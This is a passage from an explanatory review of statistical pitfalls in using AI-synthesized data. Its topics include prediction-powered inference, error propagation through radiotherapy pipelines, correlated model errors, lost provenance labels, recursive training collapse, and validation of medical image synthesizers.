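In one set of simulations, the method reduced the typical error in the standard errors from 0.088 to 0.015. But its second step normally uses only the predicted value, so it assumes that people with the same prediction have the same average outcome whatever treatment they received. The method therefore cannot recover an effect that the predictions missed. *Revisiting inference after prediction* (Motwani and Witten, 2023) showed that it is valid only under strong conditions that rarely hold, for example when the prediction model is perfect.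 *A Moment-Based Generalization to Post-Prediction Inference* (2025) confirmed that the original method produced too many false positives in some settings, and offered a revised version that did not.

A more reliable repair is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced. It requires no assumption about how good the prediction model is. Researchers collect predictions for a large group of N people and both real and predicted values for a small paired group of n people. To estimate an average, they calculate:

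estimate = mean prediction in the large group + mean of (real − predicted) in the paired group

The second term estimates the average error of the predictions and removes it. The 95% interval takes account of the uncertainty in both terms:

half-width = 1.96 × √(variance of (real − predicted) / n + variance of predictions / N)

Suppose 10,000 predictions average 5.2. In 200 cases where the real value was also measured, the real values are on average 0.4 lower than the predictions. Both the predictions and the differences have a standard deviation of 1.

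1. The naive estimate is 5.2, with a half-width of 1.96 × 1 / √10,000 = 0.02. The interval runs from 5.18 to 5.22.
2. The corrected estimate is 5.2 − 0.4 = 4.8.
3. Its half-width is 1.96 × √(1/200 + 1/10,000) = 0.14. The interval runs from 4.66 to 4.94.

The corrected interval is seven times as wide as the naive one, and the two do not overlap. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 paired cases. Increasing the number of predictions from 10,000 to a million would reduce the half-width only from 0.140 to 0.139.

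The predictions are still useful. If their errors are uncorrelated with the predicted values, the real values have a variance of 1 + 1 = 2, and the 200 real tests alone would give a half-width of 0.20. Reaching 0.14 without predictions would take about 392 real tests, so the 10,000 predictions add about as much information as 192 more real tests.

The method can also recover an effect that is missing from the synthesized data. In the amyloid trial, the company could give real PET scans to a random subset of patients in both groups. The average difference between real and predicted values (real minus predicted) would be about 0.3 lower in the drug group than in the placebo group, and the correction would add this missing effect back. All the evidence that the drug works would come from the real scans, but the synthetic ones could make the estimate more precise by accounting for some of the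 ordinary variation between patients.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested prediction-powered inference on existing datasets where they knew the answer. In one, biologists had used AlphaFold to study whether chemical modifications of proteins are more common in regions without a fixed shape. Treating the predictions as real data overestimated this association and gave a confidence interval that was far too narrow. Detecting the association took 316 real observations with prediction-powered inference and 799 without it. Detecting deforestation in the Amazon took 21 and 35. In every application, the interval calculated by treating predictions as real data missed the true value.

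### When the correction fails

In its basic form, prediction-powered inference assumes that the paired cases represent everyone else in the study, so that the average error is the same in both groups. Ordinary hospital records often violate this assumption because doctors choose whom to test. In the earlier potassium example, the model's errors averaged zero among tested patients, so a correction based on them would leave the estimate for untested patients 1.1 too high. Choosing the paired cases at random avoids this.

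Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, tested the consequences on housing data from 46,418 locations where they knew every price. When expensive homes were more likely to be in the paired group, every version of the method gave biased results. An analysis of the real prices alone was also biased, so the bias came from how the cases were chosen rather than from the use of predictions.

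Another common mistake is to train the prediction model on the same cases that researchers later use to correct it. The model fits those cases unusually well, so its errors look smaller than they are elsewhere. In one test by Song and colleagues, intervals that should have contained the true value 90% of the time did so only 51% of the time for the effect of income and 54% for the effect of night-time lights. When they kept the two sets of cases separate, both figures were close to 90%. Researchers with too little data for separate sets can use cross-fitting, repeatedly training the model on part of the data and predicting the rest.

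Poor predictions do not bias the corrected estimate, but they can make it less precise than an estimate from the real data alone. Song and colleagues show that, when real tests are few compared with predictions, the basic method improves precision only if the variance of the predictions is less than twice their covariance with the real values. The random sample in the earlier worked example, with a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.176, does not meet this condition, so a researcher would do better to ignore it. The conditional mean from the same source would improve precision, because its variance and covariance were both 0.176.

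A refinement called PPI++ gives the predictions a weight between 0 and 1, which software calculates from the data. In large samples, this makes the result at least as precise as using the real tests alone. In small samples, the weight is uncertain, and *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that predictions then help only if they are accurate enough for the number of real tests. For normally distributed data with n real tests, Song and colleagues give the minimum correlation between predictions and real results as 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.07 with 200 tests and 0.24 with 20. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, using predictions for only some kinds of cases is more efficient than using them all.

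All of these refinements still require real tests. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025) points out that prediction-powered inference is impossible when the study of interest has no real outcomes. Researchers can then only examine how much their conclusion would change under different assumptions.

### Poverty and crop burning seen from space

Economists face the same problems when they use satellite images in place of household surveys. Models can estimate the wealth of African communities from these images and explain almost 80% of the variation in a standard wealth index. But Pettersson and colleagues found that the predictions were too high for poor places and too low for rich ones. A study that used these predictions to evaluate an aid program would tend to underestimate the program's benefit.

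Surveys to correct each study are expensive, so Pettersson and colleagues propose correcting the map once, which would let many research teams use it without new surveys. The map's makers estimate k and c from survey data that they kept out of training, then subtract c from every prediction and divide by k. If k is 0.8, an apparent gain of 4 points becomes 5. Pettersson and colleagues also developed a version that uses the distribution of the predictions and does not require a straight-line relationship.

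Dividing the estimated effect by k corrects it only if the program changes the satellite images in the way that differences in wealth usually do. Families might spend a cash grant on food or school fees rather than on a new roof, so the images would show little change. If the estimated effect is zero, dividing it by a k of 0.8 still gives zero, even if the grant made families better off.

Rambachan, Singh and Viviano (2024), in *Program Evaluation with Remotely Sensed Outcomes*, surveyed leading economics journals from 2015 to 2024. Half of the papers that measured outcomes remotely trained a model to predict the outcome, then compared average predictions between treated and untreated groups. In their June 2026 draft, they prove that this approach underestimates effects in a basic setting and can reverse their direction in more complicated ones.

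One alternative starts from the fact that burning a field changes its satellite image, not the other way around. Suppose a burn score averages 0.7 for burned fields and 0.2 for unburned ones, a difference of 0.5. If paying farmers not to burn lowers the average score by 0.1 in an experiment, the share of burned fields must have fallen by 0.1 / 0.5, or 20 percentage points. Someone who read the score as a probability would report a fall of only 10 percentage points.

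Rambachan and colleagues applied their method to an experiment of this kind in India and estimated that the usual approach understated the program's effectiveness by 47%. In a separate study of household poverty, their estimates were close to those calculated from real outcomes. They also show that prediction-powered inference can be biased if the ground checks come from a different region or year, where burning may differ more or less between treated and untreated farms. Their own method can use such checks, but it requires burned fields to look the same in satellite images from both settings. That might not be true if paid farmers burned only part of each field.

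### Artificial records that match nobody

The errors so far come from adding synthesized values to real people's records. Some researchers instead generate whole artificial patients. *Magnitude and Impact of Hallucinations in Tabular Synthetic Health Data* (2025) used 12 large health datasets to test whether prediction models trained on such patients get worse as more of the records become unrealistic. The researchers created 6,354 training sets by varying the columns included, and trained seven kinds of generator on each. They counted an artificial record as a hallucination if it matched no record in the full dataset.

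The median hallucination rate was 99.1%, but higher rates barely affected how well models trained on the artificial records predicted outcomes for real patients. For most combinations of generator and prediction model, the researchers found no significant effect. In the worst case, each additional percentage point lowered the prediction score by 0.0002, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so a rise from 0% to 100% would lower the score by only 0.02.

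This is less surprising given how strict the definition was. With many columns, nearly every new combination of values counts as a hallucination, even if it describes a plausible patient. The researchers suggest that many mismatches involved columns that had little to do with the outcome. The evidence is also thinner than the size of the experiment suggests, because only about a fifth of the trained generators came from datasets where hallucination rates varied enough to include in this analysis.

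The artificial records still lost useful information. Training one common type of prediction model on them instead of real records lowered its median score in all 12 datasets, and by more than 0.1 in seven. In a Canadian COVID-19 dataset, the median score fell from 0.957 to 0.771. A small neural network's score usually fell less, and in one dataset was very slightly higher with artificial records. The hallucination rate was therefore a poor guide to how useful the records were.

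The result applies to predicting outcomes, which can succeed even when many details of a record are wrong. The researchers warn that other uses may be more sensitive to these errors, for example replacing a trial's control group with artificial patients matched to the treated ones. An error in the artificial patients' average outcome would carry directly into the estimated treatment effect.

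## How errors build up when AI outputs feed later judgments

Errors also carry over when one program's output becomes another program's input. In radiotherapy, a hospital might use one program to turn an MRI scan into a synthetic CT, a second to outline the tumor and organs on it, and a third to plan the dose. A language model might then write the summary for the patient's record. Each later program works from the previous one's output, usually without access to the original MRI.

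### How an error changes from step to step

For small errors, a simple rule describes what happens at each step:

error leaving the step = sensitivity × error entering the step + the step's own error

A step's sensitivity is how much its output changes when its input changes by one unit. Suppose the synthetic CT puts one edge of a tumor 2 mm too far out. The contouring program has a sensitivity of 0.9 to this edge and adds 1 mm of its own error, so its outline is 0.9 × 2 + 1 = 2.8 mm too far out. The planning program shapes the beam to the outline, so the beam's edge moves by the same amount. If the dose there falls by 5% of the prescribed dose per millimeter, nearby healthy tissue gets an extra 14% of the prescribed dose. In the middle of the beam, where the dose might change by only 0.1% per millimeter, the same shift causes an error of about 0.3%.

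Errors often shrink when a hospital calculates a photon dose on a synthetic CT, because scattered errors partly cancel along each beam. Errors that always point the same way are more harmful than random ones. If the dose is off by a random 1% at each of 25 sessions, the error in the total is typically 1% / √25 = 0.2%. If it is 1% too low every time, the total is 1% too low. Automatic contours can cause errors of this second kind. *A semi-automated workflow* (for cohort‐wise preparation of radiotherapy data for dose‐response modeling) 

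reports that deep-learning contours caused systematic dose errors of between −1.3% and +11% of the prescribed dose.

A random error can also become a systematic one at the next step. The same paper notes that this happens when researchers use doses with random errors to model the risk of side effects. Suppose true doses vary between patients with a standard deviation of 5 Gy (gray, the unit of radiation dose) and the recorded doses contain random errors with a standard deviation of 2.5 Gy. In a straight-line model, the estimated effect of dose on risk is then only 5² / (5² + 2.5²) = 80% of the true effect, however many patients the researchers include.

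The rule fails when an output changes abruptly at a threshold. If a summary note labels the target "covered" whenever at least 95% of the tumor gets the full dose, an error of 0.2 percentage points usually doesn't change the label, but an overestimate of that size does when the true figure is 94.9%.

### A radiotherapy chain measured from end to end

Pan, Luca and colleagues (2026), in *One-for-All Adaptive Radiotherapy Planning Agent*, measured errors along a chain of steps in which their system turns the cone-beam CT from the treatment machine into a synthetic CT, outlines the tumor and organs, and predicts a new dose. They compared their synthesizer with two others. All three had similar image scores, but the average error in tumor dose was about 1.2 Gy with theirs and 8.5 and 9.7 Gy with the others. Using the cone-beam scan directly gave an error of 22.4 Gy.

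The image scores were unlikely to reveal this difference because neither directly tested whether the CT values were right. One compared the synthetic CT with the cone-beam scan it came from, and the other measured how much the synthetic CT looked like a real one.

Contouring was also less accurate on synthetic CT. Six contouring programs did about equally well on real CT scans that software had warped to fit the patient's current anatomy, with overlaps of 0.82 to 0.94 with the reference outlines. On synthetic CT, the best program reached about 0.71 to 0.82, and the others did worse. Synthesis may not explain the whole drop, because the system is meant to use synthetic CT for patients whose anatomy has changed more.

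Pan and colleagues, who built the winning system, trained its parts together, so that errors in contours and dose also helped adjust the synthesizer. They credit this joint training for the better results. It may also make the parts depend on one another, in which case a hospital that replaced one would need to retest the whole chain. Even with joint training, when the cone-beam scan was poor, errors passed through every later step.

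Having a person draw the contours does not necessarily keep errors in a synthetic image from affecting later steps. In *Validating clinical feasibility of MRCAT and deep learning-based synthetic CT images*, a study of cervical cancer, an experienced physician outlined the tumor and organs on both real and synthetic CT. The outlines and doses matched closely for one patient, but both differed for another. The second patient's anatomy had changed slightly between the MRI and CT scans, which could account for part of the difference.

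### Counting the same evidence twice

A chain can also make the evidence for a diagnosis look stronger than it is. Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of a brain disorder, and her EEG shows a pattern that is four times as common in people with the disorder as in people without it. This factor of 4 is the pattern's likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

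1. A probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9.
2. After the EEG, the odds are 4 to 9, a probability of 4/13, or 31%.
3. A synthesizer computes an fMRI scan from the same EEG, and the scan also suggests the disorder. If her doctor treats it as an independent test with a likelihood ratio of 4, the odds become 16 to 9, a probability of 16/25, or 64%.

The probability should have stayed at 31%. Patients with the same EEG get the same synthesized scan whether or not they have the disorder, so once the EEG is known, the scan's likelihood ratio is 1. This is also true if the synthesizer draws random samples, because the random variation is unrelated to the disorder. If the doctor treats everyone whose estimated probability is above 50%, she will treat all of these patients, although only about 31 in 100 are ill.

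The synthesized scan can still help if the doctor missed something in the EEG. Suppose the full recording supports a likelihood ratio of 6, but she recognized only a pattern that supports a ratio of 4. A scan that brought out the rest could properly raise the probability to 6/15, or 40%. To find the right figure, researchers would have to study how often the two results occur together in patients with and without the disorder, because multiplying the separate likelihood ratios would give the wrong answer.

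This mistake is easier to make at later steps. If a summary note says that "EEG and fMRI both suggest" the disorder, a specialist who reads only the note cannot tell that one result came from the other.

### Models that are wrong together

A hospital might use a second model to check the first, but this helps only when the two fail on different patients. Two synthesizers trained to minimize squared error both approximate the same conditional mean. As they improve, their outputs become more similar, even for a patient whose anatomy is far from that mean. Models trained on the same public datasets can also fail on the same patients, such as those with a disease that none of the training patients had.

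Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. If their separate error rates on false claims are p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ:

rate of shared error = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

With error rates of 10% and 5%, the models would both misjudge 0.5% of false claims if their errors were independent. At a correlation of 0.36, this rises to 2.9%. The maximum is 5%, which occurs when the less accurate model shares every error of the more accurate one.

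Choosing models from different developers may do little to reduce shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 language models on true and false statements, using simple classifiers to read the models' judgments from their internal activity. With one type of classifier, the error correlation averaged 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them. But the rate of shared error fell only from 9.8% within families to 8.9% across them, and with another type of classifier, the rate was slightly higher across families. The individual models' accuracy mattered as much as their diversity.

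Adding more models has a similar limit. If n estimates all have the same error variance and a correlation of r between their errors, their average is as precise as that of this many independent estimates:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.591 between different models' errors in estimating quantities, so thirty estimates were worth only about 1.65 independent ones. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 among three language models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

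A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Better models may not solve this problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

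These figures come from language models answering questions, so they do not measure how strongly the errors of medical image synthesizers are correlated. The SynthRAD2025 competition gives some reason for concern, though. Its teams all received the same training scans, and in the chest example the three leading methods all had their largest errors in bone and lung. A real X-ray image of the patient would be a better check in those areas than a second synthesizer, because it adds information that the MRI scan lacks.

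### When a range becomes one number

When a program passes on only its best estimate, information about how uncertain that estimate is gets lost. In the earlier example, a synthetic amyloid scan had an SUVR of 1.35, just above the threshold of 1.29. If the model's errors are normally distributed around zero and unrelated to the predicted value, the chance that the true value is above the threshold is only about 63%. The patient's record may still read "amyloid positive", and a program that checks eligibility for treatment would then treat that label as certain.

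*CUTE-MRI* (2025) describes a way to keep the range of plausible results. Its model produces many plausible MRI images from an incomplete scan. A second program outlines an organ on each image and calculates the organ's volume, and the spread of the volumes shows how uncertain the final result is. The same approach could work with synthesizers that can generate multiple possible outputs from the same input.

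Averaging the images first would give a different result. A lesion that could be in either of two places leaves only a faint trace at each place in the average image, and the outlining program may miss both. The measured volume would then be zero, even though every plausible image contains a full-sized lesion.

Researchers have mostly carried uncertainty through only part of a chain of steps. Hémon, Lebret and colleagues (2026), in *An Uncertainty Estimation Framework for Dose Accumulation in Adaptive Radiotherapy*, studied nine patients with cervical cancer. Software must align each day's scan with the original planning scan before adding up the doses from all the sessions. They used eight networks to produce different alignments and calculated a range for the total dose. On average, this range covered 96.3% of the reference dose curve for the tumor region.

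Their calculation left out errors in the CT images computed from the daily cone-beam scans, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. Hémon and colleagues say that no unified method yet combines the uncertainty from synthesis, contouring, alignment and dose. Developers can estimate the synthesis part. *A digital-twin framework for forecasting treatment-day imaging with contour uncertainty* (2026) reports that uncertainty maps for synthetic CT correlate with errors in CT values and proton range, but it cites a review that found no standard for reporting uncertainty. Without a standard, it is harder for one company's planning program to use another's map.

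### When the label disappears

A file can also lose its provenance, the record of whether a real test produced it. For example, a hospital may label an image "synthetic CT" in a text field stored with it, and that field may be lost if someone exports the image as an ordinary picture file.

Shahriyar, Sehili and colleagues (2026), in *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence*, tested whether a research repository could recognize generated chest X-rays that weren't labeled as generated. One automated check judged each image's technical quality, and another estimated from the pixels whether a model had generated it. The second check's training data included images from one generator, Cheff, but none from SynthCheX, a collection made with another.

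| Images | Passed quality check | Passed origin check | Passed both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine (2,297) | 74.7% | 95.2% | 71.2% |
| Generated, Cheff (1,000) | 66.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Generated, SynthCheX (5,000) | 53.1% | 6.5% | 3.0% |

The checks stopped most of the generated images, but 152 from SynthCheX passed both, and the repository would have rejected more than a quarter of the genuine images. An origin check trained on images from both generators caught all 6,000 generated images. Repositories can therefore do well at detecting images from generators they have examples of, but they will not have examples from every new generator.

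Ordinary differences between genuine images caused larger problems. When the researchers compressed the images as JPEGs at a common setting, the origin check wrongly flagged 820 of 1,000 genuine X-rays. Adjusting its threshold reduced the false flags to 65, but the check then caught only 486 of 1,000 SynthCheX images. Training it on compressed and resized images raised the number caught to 906. On genuine X-rays from another collection, the original check wrongly flagged 568 of 957.

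Even a perfect origin check could not establish that the examination described in the record took place, because a genuine X-ray might belong to a different patient or date. But a generated X-ray is harmless if its supplier declares it as training material. Shahriyar and colleagues therefore propose recording an image's source and purpose separately from any judgment about its pixels.

They demonstrated such a registry with eight images. It rejected every unsupported claim that an image came from a clinical examination, but accepted generated images declared as training data. They also tested importing the records into another repository. A permissive import program marked records with missing verification fields as trusted, while a stricter one marked their origin as "unknown". Every transfer therefore has to preserve the label, and the receiving program must not treat a missing label as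 proof that an image is real.

### Models trained on earlier models' output

If generated records lose their labels, developers may train new models on them without realizing it. He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) studied an extreme version of this problem in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, using more than 800,000 synthetic data points, including reports, clinical notes and X-ray images. They trained a model on real data, used it to generate a new dataset, trained the next model only on that dataset, and repeated this over four generations. Each new model started from the same general-purpose model, so any decline came from the training data. No one checked or corrected the data between generations.

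In one experiment, the models wrote reports on 9,781 real chest X-rays. The share of unique reports fell from 96.2% to 0.9%. False reassurance, meaning reports of "no acute findings" despite a serious condition, rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. Detection of pleural effusion, fluid around the lungs, fell from 83% to almost zero, even though the models still received the real images. The main problem was omission, since the rate of invented findings stayed at about 20%.

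The results for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, are harder to interpret. Detection fell from 82% to 30%, but by another count the share of images in which the models identified the condition rose from 34.2% to 95.2%. The counts may differ because the second included phrases such as "no pneumothorax".

In a separate experiment with radiology reports alone, masses, nodules and fractures had disappeared from the sampled reports by the fourth generation. This probably happened partly because the program chose each word from only the most likely options that together made up 95% of the probability. If "no fracture" has a probability of 97% and "fracture" has 3%, the program will always write "no fracture", and the next model will learn from reports in which fractures never occur.

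Part of this experiment used GPT-2, a small, old language model, so the speed of the decline may not apply to current systems. A larger model trained on eye clinic notes failed differently. Its vocabulary more than tripled as it began using irrelevant words, while terms for the types of glaucoma became 78.5% less frequent. A developer who measured only the variety of words would have mistaken this for an improvement. In generated X-rays, the share of female patients fell from 47% to 31%.

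He et al. conclude that mixing in real data and filtering for quality effectively preserved diversity. Adding real data clearly helped. Their score for how poorly a model predicted real reports rose from about 5 to 212 after four generations without real data, but only to 8 with 25% real data. Filtering added less. At 25% real data, it raised the number of distinct words from 43 to 93, compared with several thousand for the first model. Using 75% real data gave the most consistent protection, while generating more synthetic data did not prevent the decline.

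These remedies also require developers to know which records are real, both to keep the share of real data at 75% and to run the filter, which compared generated records with real ones.

Hospital records are unlikely to deteriorate this quickly, because they still contain a lot of real data and clinicians correct some of the generated text. How fast they could deteriorate depends partly on how much generated text they contain. He et al. cite figures that 31.5% of US hospitals had put generative AI into clinical use by 2024 and another 24.7% planned to do so soon. These are shares of hospitals rather than of records, and a hospital may use AI for only a few kinds of notes.

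### Whether clinicians catch the errors

Clinicians can catch many errors when correcting the text is their main task. In a study by He and colleagues, two physicians edited 100 generated discharge summaries until they were acceptable. The physicians changed 57% of the text from the first model, which had learned from real summaries, and about 88% from the third and fourth generations. A doctor approving dozens of fluent notes at the end of a shift may read less carefully.

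Errors from an early step are harder to find in a finished product. Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026), in *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, gave five medical physicists 20 automatically generated prostate plans, five of which contained planted mistakes. The mistakes were in either the prescribed dose or the safety margin, the extra tissue a plan includes around the target in case the patient moves.

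The physicists caught 80% of the wrong prescriptions and flagged no correct ones. Two of them missed every wrong margin. The other three caught every wrong margin but recognized only 13%, 31% and 63% of the correct ones as correct.

Radiotherapy plans with a wrong margin looked acceptable because the software had checked the dose against the same wrong margin. When checked against the correct margin, the median dose reaching nearly all of the prostate target fell from 59.0 to 56.2 Gy, below the required 57 Gy. Similarly, a dose plan based on a wrong synthetic CT can pass its checks because they use the same CT.

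For half the plans, the researchers put "StandardMargin" or "NonStandardMargin" in the name of the outlined region, but this did not help. Reviewers might also miss a "synthetic" label if they do not expect it there. The study was small, all five physicists worked at one institution, and the planted mistakes imitated users' wrong entries rather than a model's errors.

AI output may also influence the reviewers who check it. *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy* describes earlier observations that physicians' outlines of pelvic organs differed less when they adjusted AI-generated outlines than when they drew their own. The paper presents this as a sign that they tended to follow the AI, although the AI could instead have helped them all to draw more accurately. If physicians do tend to follow the AI, several who approve the same outline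 provide less independent confirmation than their number suggests.

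## How a synthesizer is validated

Reviewers who see only a finished plan or report miss many errors, so a hospital needs to know how often a synthesizer fails before it relies on one. The evidence ranges from image scores to trials that follow patients for years. It can be sorted into five levels:

| Level | What researchers compare | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | The output and the same patient's real test | Whether small but important features are right |
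| Gain | The output and a trivial guess, and the output and the source measurement alone | Whether the gain is large enough for any particular use |
| Task performance | How well a person or program does a defined task, such as finding tumors, with the output and with the real test | Whether doctors would treat the same patients |
| Decision agreement | The decisions that follow from the output and from the real test, in patients who had both | Whether the changed decisions help or harm |
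| Patient outcomes | The health of patients randomly assigned to the synthesized test or to usual care | Rare failures, and how later versions of the software behave |

### From similarity to outcomes

Some similarity scores, such as mean absolute error, compare each output with the same patient's real test. Others, such as the Fréchet inception distance (FID), compare whole collections of images. A neural network reduces each image to a list of numbers, and the FID measures how much the averages and spread of those numbers differ between the real and synthetic sets. Shuffling the outputs among patients would not change the FID. Chung, El Darzi and colleagues (2026) point out in *CRAFT* that such scores do not show whether a single image meets the criteria for a disease. Chaudhry, Prasanna and Singh (2026), in *Evaluating the clinical plausibility of generative AI synthesized images*, make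 a similar criticism of structural similarity and have radiologists rate anatomy, signs of disease and image quality separately.

Doctors' opinions are more useful when they concern the patient, not how the image looks. *Quality Assessment and Model Training Impact of Synthetic Images* (Folguera-Profitós and Piera-Jiménez, 2026) reviewed 160 studies of synthetic medical images. Only 50 used human readers, and the most common task was to tell real images from synthetic ones. In *Generative adversarial networks-based Image-to-Image translation allows tumor consistency prediction*, two neuroradiologists did this for 150 MRI images and were right 48.7% and 52.0% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the synthetic images looked realistic, but this is not evidence that the tumors in them were correct.

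A similarity score also means little until researchers compare it with what a trivial method achieves. One way to express the gain is:

skill = 1 − (synthesizer's error / baseline's error)

A skill of 0 means that the synthesizer does no better than the baseline, and 1 means that it makes no errors. The best MRI method in SynthRAD2025 had a skill of 0.79, with an error of 64.8 HU against 309.3 HU for a baseline that treats the body as water. NVCode had a skill of about 0.09 against a baseline that always guesses a new person's average fMRI signal. The two skills are based on different kinds of error, but that can't explain such a large gap.

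A synthesizer that beats a trivial guess may still tell a doctor nothing more than the source measurement she already has. *Deep‐Learning Generated Synthetic Material Decomposition Images Based on Single‐Energy CT* describes a direct test of this. After doctors remove a clot from a brain artery, a bright area on CT can be fresh bleeding or leftover contrast agent. Two radiologists tried to tell which it was, first from the ordinary CT and then from images that a network had computed from that CT. This order is a weakness because people may do better on a second look at any image. Researchers can control for that by having another group look at the ordinary CT twice.

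A synthesizer that improves images on average may still perform poorly on a task, because the improvement may be in parts of the image that the task doesn't use. In *Generating synthetic CEM from low-energy images using deep learning*, three readers found 87.4% of abnormal breast findings on real contrast mammograms but 72.1% on synthetic ones.

A synthesizer can perform well on a task and still lead to different decisions than real measurements would. Researchers often report how frequently a sick patient gets a higher score than a healthy one. If a synthesizer halved every patient's result, this figure would stay the same, but hardly any patients would reach the treatment threshold.

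Decision agreement reveals that problem, but a single percentage can hide lost and added treatments. Suppose the real test leads doctors to treat 100 of 1,000 patients, and the synthesized test leads them to treat 80, including 60 of the original 100. The decisions agree for 94% of patients, yet 40 patients lose their treatment and 20 others get one they would not have had. A program that never recommended treatment would reach 90% agreement. Researchers should therefore report lost and added treatments separately. They should also measure how often two real tests of the same patient lead to different decisions, since no synthesizer can be expected to agree with a real test more often than a second real test does.

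Even perfect agreement with the real test would not show that patients benefit, because the real test may itself lead to useless treatment. A synthesized test can also be right when it disagrees with the real one, as calculated LDL cholesterol sometimes is. Randomized trials avoid this problem by measuring health directly, and they include effects that a laboratory comparison omits, such as delays and doctors who ignore the result. But trials are slow, and two tests can produce equal outcomes because the result rarely affects what happens to a patient.

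### Quality scores that stopped predicting

García-Hidalgo and colleagues (2026) tested whether common quality scores for artificial data predict its usefulness. They worked with radiomics, in which software turns a scan into numbers describing a tumor's shape and texture, and developers train models on those numbers. The researchers used three generators to make artificial data from 50 public datasets, calculated five quality scores, and measured how much the artificial data improved a model in a simulated test at another site. OC Academy's *Why Synthetic Radiomics Data Fails Clinical Validation* summarizes the experiment.

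In the pooled results, better quality scores went with larger improvements, but the relationship disappeared within any single generator. The paper's title calls this an ecological fallacy, the mistake of assuming that a pattern between groups also holds inside each group.

For example, suppose that generators A, B and C have average quality scores of 60, 70 and 80, and that their data change a model's accuracy by −2, 0 and +2 points on average. Each generator's quality varies between datasets, but this variation is unrelated to accuracy. Across all the results, accuracy will rise with quality score, but raising B's score from 68 to 72 will not improve accuracy. In the experiment, choosing the generator with the best quality score gave worse results than training on real data alone. The moderate correlations between image error and dose error in SynthRAD2025 may partly arise in the same way.

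García-Hidalgo and colleagues showed that a developer needs to check the link between a score and a use separately for each system. They studied training data, not how well a score predicts errors in one patient's synthesized scan.

### What the FDA researchers' ScoreCard grades

Scientists at the FDA have built a broader test of artificial image collections. Kahaki, Webber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fidelity*, released it in November as free software called the ScoreCard Toolkit. It is based on seven criteria:

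- Congruence: how closely the distribution of features in the synthetic images matches that in real ones.
- Coverage: how much of the variety in the real images the synthetic ones include.
- Constraint: whether the images obey known rules, such as limits on the shape of a cell or skull.
- Completeness: whether the dataset includes the information its users need, such as patients' ages.
- Consistency: whether completeness is similar across groups of patients and over time.
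- Comprehension: whether the documentation explains how someone made the data and what they are for.
- Compliance: whether the supplier has followed the relevant laws and policies.

The software calculates numbers for the first five. Users assess comprehension with a list of questions, and the toolkit leaves compliance to the supplier.

For constraint, Kahaki and colleagues define a violation rate for N images:

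constraint violation rate = (number of images that break at least one rule) / N

The combined rate is the share of images that break at least one rule, so an image that breaks three rules counts once. Suppose there are 160 images and five rules, and five images break each rule. If the same five images break every rule, the combined rate is 5/160 = 3.1%. If each violation is in a different image, it is 25/160 = 15.6%. The rates for the individual rules are the same in both cases, so they cannot replace the combined rate.

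In a demonstration with 160 synthetic tissue images, between 1% and 5% of the images fell outside the range of the real images on individual features, but that range came from only 16 real images. This test can flag a rare but genuine shape and pass an ordinary shape in the wrong place. The toolkit also detected that 44% of the data fields accompanying the synthetic images were empty, compared with 12% in the real dataset, although the images themselves matched well.

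Simulated head CT scans scored worst. A program made them by applying the physics of a scanner to variations of one digital head. On a similarity measure where 1 means identical, the scans with contrast scored 0.032. Their brightness varied much less than that of real scans from many hospitals and machines. A low score here shows the collection is narrow, but individual scans may still be realistic.

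ScoreCard does not test whether a synthetic image is accurate for an individual patient. The synthetic mammograms in the demonstration did not represent real patients, so there was no patient's anatomy to compare them with. A hospital that ran the toolkit on a year of synthetic CTs might learn that they had become less varied than real scans, but not that a particular patient's skull was shown 5 mm too thick. Kahaki and colleagues state that their results do not establish clinical validity. They propose no universal pass mark and are still studying whether the scores predict performance on later tasks.

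Such tests may be needed more if companies start to use artificial images as evidence. Healthcare in Europe's *Building trust in AI-generated health data* (2026) describes another new statistical tool from a collaboration led by Virginia Tech, meant to check whether AI-generated images are accurate enough for clinical trials of imaging devices.

### A sound paired study

To find out how often a synthesizer leads to the wrong decision, researchers need patients who had both the source and the target measurement, taken close enough together that little changed in between, and the choice of these patients matters as much as their number.

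Testing a synthesizer on consecutive patients, meaning everyone eligible who comes to the clinic in a given period, shows how it performs in ordinary use. If researchers instead select clear cases of disease and health, the test is too easy. Positive results will also seem more reliable than they are in ordinary use, where fewer patients are ill, as with the ECG alarms for high potassium.

A consecutive sample may contain very few abnormal cases, though. At 1% prevalence, researchers need 40,000 patients to find 400 with the disease. They can therefore add a second sample of patients known to have rare or difficult conditions, use it only to measure how often the synthesizer misses or distorts those conditions, and report the results separately.

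Some test patients should come from hospitals that supplied no training data. The review *Radiomics* reports that fewer than 30% of radiomics models undergo any such external test, and that the ranking score described above often falls by more than 0.15 when they do. One outside hospital may not be enough. Peng, Lam and colleagues (2026) trained a model on only artificial photographs to find detached retinas, in *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?* On a scale where 0.5 is guessing, it scored 0.963 on one outside dataset and 0.663 on another. A comparison model trained on real photographs fell slightly further, from 0.937 to 0.628, so the artificial images were probably not the main cause of the drop.

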